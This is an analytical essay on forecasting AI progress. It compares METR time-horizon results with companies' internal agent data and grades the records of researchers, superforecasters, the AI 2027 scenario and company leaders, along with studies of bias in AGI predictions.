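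METR was reasonably open about its possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free in the work, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden material would not have made the speed-up look smaller. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from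 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate of about two is therefore credible, but Lifland and colleagues built their forecasts for 2027 on a number that almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR can verify.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published more of its internal data than Anthropic did, and the results look less impressive than METR's curve. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on November 18 with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", covers how researchers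 use agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take OpenAI's researchers two to four hours. This figure can be consistent with the September announcement, because a system that can do some tasks lasting a few days may still fail at most of them.

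Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used this report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's curve greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. His calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model's ECI score.
2. Convert it into a METR time horizon at 80% success, using the past relationship between the two measures.
3. From the company's data, take the length of task that its agents complete 80% of the time.
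4. Divide the horizon from step 2 by the length from step 3.

For the companies' own models, this gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also converted the score of the leading model on September 1 to a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114.

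In an addendum, Naam answers critics who questioned whether ECI was the right index, suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and pointed out that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible.

The choice of index probably does not explain the gap. If the ratio of 33 also uses the 12-minute figure, the horizon from step 2 is about 6.6 hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so this corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours. Although the conversion adds error, the result is close to the working week that METR's update reportedly found directly for GPT-6 Astra.

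If Anthropic's models are ahead, that could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the best model from any company with work done by OpenAI's or Google's models. It cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use the same model on both sides. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the same data, and Naam calls its failure to do so irresponsible.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that does not exist or to use a file it cannot open. No AI would succeed at these, and even a small share of them reduces an 80% horizon dramatically. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on tasks that can be done. On METR's curve, adding impossible tasks of every length would change the measured horizons as follows:

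| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 hours | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 3.9 hours | 27 minutes |
| 15% | 3.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| 19% | 2.9 hours | 2 minutes |

If 19% of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, that alone could produce a gap of about 33 times at 80% success. If 20% were impossible, the AI would have no 80% horizon, because it could not reach 80% even on the shortest tasks. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes his ratios highly sensitive to the share of impossible tasks.

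But impossible tasks cannot plausibly explain the 46% success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of about 33 hours should complete roughly 89% of tasks that take two to four hours. For that rate to fall to 46%, nearly half the tasks would have to be impossible, and researchers are unlikely to have delegated so many impossible tasks. OpenAI's models do perform worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original test. OpenAI reported this gap, according to Newsroom America.

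Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base task lengths on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's lengths refer to its own researchers, who already know the code and the project. If OpenAI's researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR's staff were on their own software, 12 minutes of a researcher's time would equal 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. This correction is rough, because METR compared its staff with newcomers on only a few tasks. An optimist predicting when AI will replace experienced employees also cannot use it, because the right standard is then those employees' own speed.

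If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a constant gap between horizons on tests and in real work, even a 133-fold one, would delay the optimists' dates by only about two years. The slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon from June to October is stronger evidence against those dates. Differences in whose time was measured would not explain the slow growth, because they would affect the June and October figures equally. But the period is short, and employees may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

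### What happened to programmers' output

AI's test scores have risen most in programming, so any effect on real work should appear there first. METR ran the earliest careful experiment in 2025. It had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa recalls (Kwa (2026)).

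That result is out of date as a measure of AI, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and some had little practice with them. METR's later estimate, a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, is probably too low. By 2026 many developers did not want to work without AI, which Kwa writes ruled out another randomized trial. The lesson about self-reports is still useful. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff, partly because METR's own research had found that people are bad at judging how AI affects their speed.

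*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm needed it, because developers under orders to produce more can propose smaller or less important changes.

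According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Most of the extra code therefore did not lead to extra products, and the extra products did not bring a similar increase in downloads.

Kwa's note gives a way to estimate how much of an increase in code should carry over. If programmers produce M times as much code, coding used to take up a share β of their working time, and AI does not speed up the rest of their work, then a standard economic model gives:

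increase in total output = M^β

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of their work, their total output was 2.8 times as high. Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, because some of the code is barely useful or wordier than people would write, but notes that others at METR disagree. The company's overall progress would speed up less, since research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output makes progress 1.77 times as fast.

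This is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's assessment, but the study of software releases suggests that the formula may give too high a figure. Coding output rose by 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level. If coding were half the work, releases should have risen to 1.67 times their earlier level, but they rose to only 1.3 times. The formula would give 1.3 only if coding were about a quarter of the work. Research at an AI company may depend more on code than selling software does, so coding's share may be larger at Anthropic, but a forecaster should not assume that it is half.

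Checking also takes time. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a researcher three hours, it saves an average of 83 minutes before checking. Delegating the task saves about an hour if the researcher can check the result in 20 minutes, but wastes time if checking takes an hour and a half. An AI can therefore be very useful for code with good automatic tests and useless for a strategy document that would take as long to write, even if it is right equally often.

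### What a forecaster can infer from the scores

METR's horizons are good evidence about how soon AI will do longer pieces of well-specified work that people or programs can check quickly. AI companies do a lot of this work, so the horizons also help predict how much AI will speed up their research. They do not support a date for AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, because that definition includes jobs that consist mostly of deciding what to do, and nobody has measured how fast AI is improving at those.

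A forecaster can instead start from the companies' data. Going from OpenAI's 12 minutes to a 40-hour week, still at 80% success, takes 7.6 doublings. The date depends almost entirely on how long each one takes:

| Doubling time on real work | Date of an 80% horizon of one week |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | end of 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2031 |
| 2 years | early 2040s |

The first two rates come from METR's tests, and the third is an example of much slower growth. OpenAI's figures from June to October suggest slower growth than the first rate, but four months of data from one company are not enough to choose between the other two.

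## How recent forecasts have scored

Forecasters were choosing between fast and slow growth rates like these before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many of their deadlines have now passed. Most groups expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and superforecasters were among the furthest off. But the heads of AI companies more often gave dates that were too early.

### What AI researchers expected

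AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The first two asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander checked the answers against events up to 2023.

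The 2016 forecasts looked well calibrated. Six milestones came sooner than the median forecast, and six came later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% interval. The 2022 forecasts were much too late. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

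Several of those nine had happened before the survey went out. For example, a program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Some respondents may have suspected a trick question, so the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey are a fairer test. The median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

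Alexander suspects that many respondents simply gave a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. People who do this give the same number whenever they are asked, so their predicted dates move back a year every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date moved back three years, half of the six that this habit alone would produce. Luck may therefore explain much of the good result in 2016, because "about six years" was right for many tasks then but wrong for the same tasks in 2022. Respondents also had little idea which tasks AI would manage first. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to do a task and whether it had done so was only 0.1 to 0.2.

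Their dates for human-level AI were even less stable. In 2016 the median was 2061 when the question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when it was about every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median for the first version moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and if that year's news caused the 13-year shift, the estimate was never very firm.

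The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reports this figure in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), his scorecard of 18 months of AI forecasts. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

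Other forecasters were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result, though Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

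Another optimist, Aidan McLau, put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium problem during 2025. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, correctly marked this forecast false, but AI solved such a problem only eight months after McLau's deadline. Until an event happens, short deadlines favor people who don't expect it soon, so a grader looking at 2025 alone would have ranked McLau below the researchers who expected to wait until 2054.

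### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was more careful than a survey. According to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on it. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and revised their forecasts in four stages. The institute rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people more accurate.

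By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of the results concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
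| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the ratio of their probabilities gives a rough measure of how much better the experts did. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent, and multiplying their ratios to get about 65 overstates the experts' advantage. The true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result, which is between two and four. This is a modest reason to trust the experts more about AI.

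Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated progress on carbon capture and green hydrogen. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts again made the larger error. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever field they work in, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

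Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the extended trend either. This supports the trend-based optimists' method over short periods, though they still have to choose which trend to extend.

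### One-year forecasts by people who expected AGI soon

The website AI Digest found a group that did much better on tests. Around the end of 2024, it invited its readers and followers to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

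| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
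| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's success was partly due to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Belief in early AGI does not explain the group's success, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later. That difference was small enough to be chance.

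The respondents were less accurate about matters outside the tests. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its own rating of the risk that its models help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. They also underestimated revenue by half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from.

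Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, slightly more than the expected 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found far worse overconfidence among readers of his website. In late 2024 he asked them 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 and requested ranges with a 90% chance of being right. One question asked what share of the human contestants the best AI would beat in a major programming competition. A reader with no idea could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right. Instead, readers gave such narrow ranges that at least half of them will be wrong whatever the result, when only a tenth should be.

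Carlini (2025) saw the same overconfidence on every question, both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful. One bad question would not prove much, because a single event can surprise all the well-calibrated people who share the same information. Carlini published this before grading the answers, but the overconfidence was already visible because the ranges contradict one another, so some must be wrong whatever happens.

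### The expert panel's dates

The LEAP panel questioned the same people repeatedly to avoid some of the weaknesses of a single survey. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, and began monthly rounds in June 2025. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds.

Its forecasts of test scores are already out of date. In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In the April and May 2026 round, forecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. Three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of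 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Participants in the same round predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the best model's 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, its 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours. AI may therefore have reached the eight-hour mark already, though only on METR's software tasks.

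The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both groups thought that 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. Forecasters who predicted test results several years too late could also be predicting AGI too late, but no test score measures what the definition of AGI used here requires.

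The panel has raised its estimate of AI's importance only slightly. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Critics objected to the wording of another of the panel's questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the slow option included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no slower option, and the critics thought this pushed people toward faster forecasts. One of the study's authors replied that panelists were picking the closest match, so the slow option also covered anything slower.

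A second objection, that the results had been misreported, was correct. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give that answer, and so might an expert who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after a blogger called titotal explained the error, according to a note in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

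The AGI question does not have this fault, because it asks for the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer still depends on when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the AI is built.

### Why Todd's forecasts were too low

In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He joined the LEAP panel that August and made formal forecasts, which he graded in October 2026:

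| Measure | Todd's forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming competition problems) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks that people do with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
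| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by end of 2026 | Probably lower |

By his count, three of his five forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and he greatly underestimated progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. The group AI Digest surveyed was even more optimistic about FrontierMath, and its median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than his for the end of 2026.

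Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easiest to see in odds. A model that solves 2% of problems solves one for every 49 it fails. If steady progress keeps doubling those odds, its score goes up like this:

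2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%, 95%

Going from 2% to 40% takes five doublings of the odds of a correct answer, and five more lead to 95%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40% between late 2024 and the end of 2025 and had nearly reached 95% by September 2026. At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have expected a score near 80% a year later by extrapolating percentage points, or about 95% by extrapolating doublings. Extrapolating doublings works only while a test still has problems of suitable difficulty, and Todd had seen only part of the rise to 40% when he made his forecast. He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

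### Revenue and OpenAI's corrected figures

Companies' revenue is one of the few real-world quantities that several groups have forecast. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure for OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI calculated that the right starting total was about $6.4 billion rather than $4.7 billion. Even if revenue had tripled from there, as the bolder respondents expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

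Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd counts this as another underestimate, because the total had reached $100 billion by July. But his figures need checking against a later correction to OpenAI's reported revenue. News reports in September put that revenue at $70 billion a year. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do, and that OpenAI's revenue by its usual method was about $50 billion.

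His conclusion still holds after the correction, because he estimates Anthropic's September revenue at around $65 billion, which together with OpenAI's $50 billion makes about $115 billion. Counting Anthropic's partner sales in OpenAI's stricter way would lower this total, but Anthropic's share would have to fall below $40 billion to bring it under $90 billion. The July date is less certain. If OpenAI's July figure was also $20 billion too high, the combined total that month was only about $80 billion, and the companies passed $90 billion slightly later.

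Todd's own forecast of $225 billion fares worse after the correction. He conceded that it might be too optimistic, though still within his range. To reach it, the two companies would have to nearly double their September revenue by the end of December, unless other companies made up the difference. OpenAI's revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in December 2026.

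### How AI 2027 compares with events

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 contained enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared the actual pace of change in each predicted quantity with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. New data had raised this to about 75% by July, and Todd cites an August estimate of 70% to 90%.

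Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario predicted AI companies would reach that level. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

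The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66% in February. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower, less flattering figures, but a difference this large is a reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75% of the pace, counting from April 2025, the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later, while AI's help with research would bring them forward.

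This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, which described the single future its authors considered most likely, with a timeline earlier than their median forecast. But most of the grades cover the period before the predicted automation of research, which the rest of the scenario depends on. The scenario also does far worse on Naam's comparison with real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

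### Dates from company leaders

Several heads of AI companies have made predictions whose deadlines have now passed. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this mostly false, adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In March 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", counting only code that companies actually use. A reader objected that Amodei might have meant lines of code, an easier target, but doubted that he was right even by that measure.

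Sam Altman suggested that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and found that only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. Five forecasts chosen because they were well known are too few to compare with a forecasting tournament, and Altman's was too vague to grade with much confidence.

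According to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), Altman conceded in August that the shift to an AI economy was slower than he and others had expected, and he blamed people's old habits. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued something similar about adoption, but Altman did not withdraw his expectations of what AI would be able to do.

Less famous optimists were further off. One predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected AI to score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score jessicata found was 37.2%. Most of the forecasts for 2025 on the list were too optimistic, but, as jessicata acknowledges, people who make striking short-term predictions usually do so because they expect AI to be impressive. The list also includes a correct prediction by a skeptic, Gary Marcus, that no system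 would do more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

Some optimists at AI companies were right. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks longer than eight hours with a 50% success rate.

Todd thinks that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Tripling a six-month forecast, the upper end of his range, adds only a year, but tripling an AGI forecast can add several. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The end of 2027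 was three years away, so tripling the wait moves the date to the end of 2033. Altman predicted AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would become roughly 2037 under the same rule. Both dates are still well before the LEAP panel's 2050.

### From test scores to AGI

Nearly all of these grades are for forecasts about tests, made one to three years ahead. A forecaster can be right about the tests and still wrong about AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still give a late date, because he thinks they are a poor guide to how near AGI is. We therefore can't tell from a 94% score on FrontierMath which of them is right.

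Forecasters who did well on the tournament's short-term questions disagreed about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, a good record over three years is little reason to prefer someone's forecast for 2050.

These grades also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one unusually fast period of AI progress since 2024 raised scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at the same time. Forecasters therefore look right or wrong on all of these tests depending on whether they expected the fast trend to continue or the old one to return. There are fewer forecasts about the wider world, and their errors went in different directions. Revenue grew faster than most people expected, and public concern grew more slowly. Most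 forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

No test that both sides accept has settled a forecast of AGI. The programmer Victor Taelin came close to providing one when he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, as competently as he could. jessicata marked the forecast false. AI now meets Taelin's definition, because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But hardly anyone who uses the LEAP panel's definition would say that AGI has arrived.

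The tournament's test for AGI relies on one person's judgment. One question in its next group, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave it about a 21% chance by 2050, but in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. The two answers contradict each other unless the superforecasters expected Bostrom to accept something much weaker as AGI.

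## Whether forecasts reflect the evidence or the forecaster

Track records can't yet show whose date for AGI is right, so people often judge a forecast by who made it. They suspect that optimists want to attract investors or hope AGI will save them from dying, and that skeptics want to protect their academic standing. Researchers have tested some of these suspicions.

### The study of 95 predictions

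The best-known test comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studies the dangers of AGI. Wang and Potter had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year:

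- If the prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If it gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If it summarized a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If it concerned only a weaker or stronger AI than the human-level kind, he used its date unchanged.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, only 20% would have fallen in that range. One cynical explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career.

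The cluster is weak evidence for this, as Armstrong and Sotala partly acknowledge. Their midpoint rule may have created some of it, because the rule could turn a prediction of "within 40 years" into a prediction of 20. A forecaster can also have an honest reason to keep saying 20 years. If AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery with a 3.4% chance of happening each year, there is always about an even chance that the discovery will happen within the next 20 years. But decades without success should make such a forecaster lower the 3.4%. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which analyzes a cleaned version of the same data, finds that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away.

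A second suspicion is that people predict AGI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the years reportedly matched for everyone, but nobody kept the data.

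The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, does not hold for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall that close by chance. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits, as they would if people chose dates within their own lifetimes. The correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, which is practically zero. The law might still hold for mind copying, which would save a person from death more directly than AGI would.

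Fear of death is only one possible source of wishful thinking. AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who think AGI will be good for society expect it sooner. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that respondents who wanted to develop more powerful AI as fast as possible held different technical beliefs from those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI. Their wishes may have shaped their beliefs, but the reverse is just as plausible, since a person who thinks AGI will be easy to control has less reason to delay it.

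### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most famous result was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AGI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and graphs of the two groups were almost identical. They saw no sign that expertise helped.

Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet. The published data recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but not whether the person was an expert. That entry was given for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, the same numbers as in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

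"Expert authority" apparently meant that a prediction relied on an expert's judgment without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel was among the non-experts, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who published the quotation that Minsky said was made up. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups.

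Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

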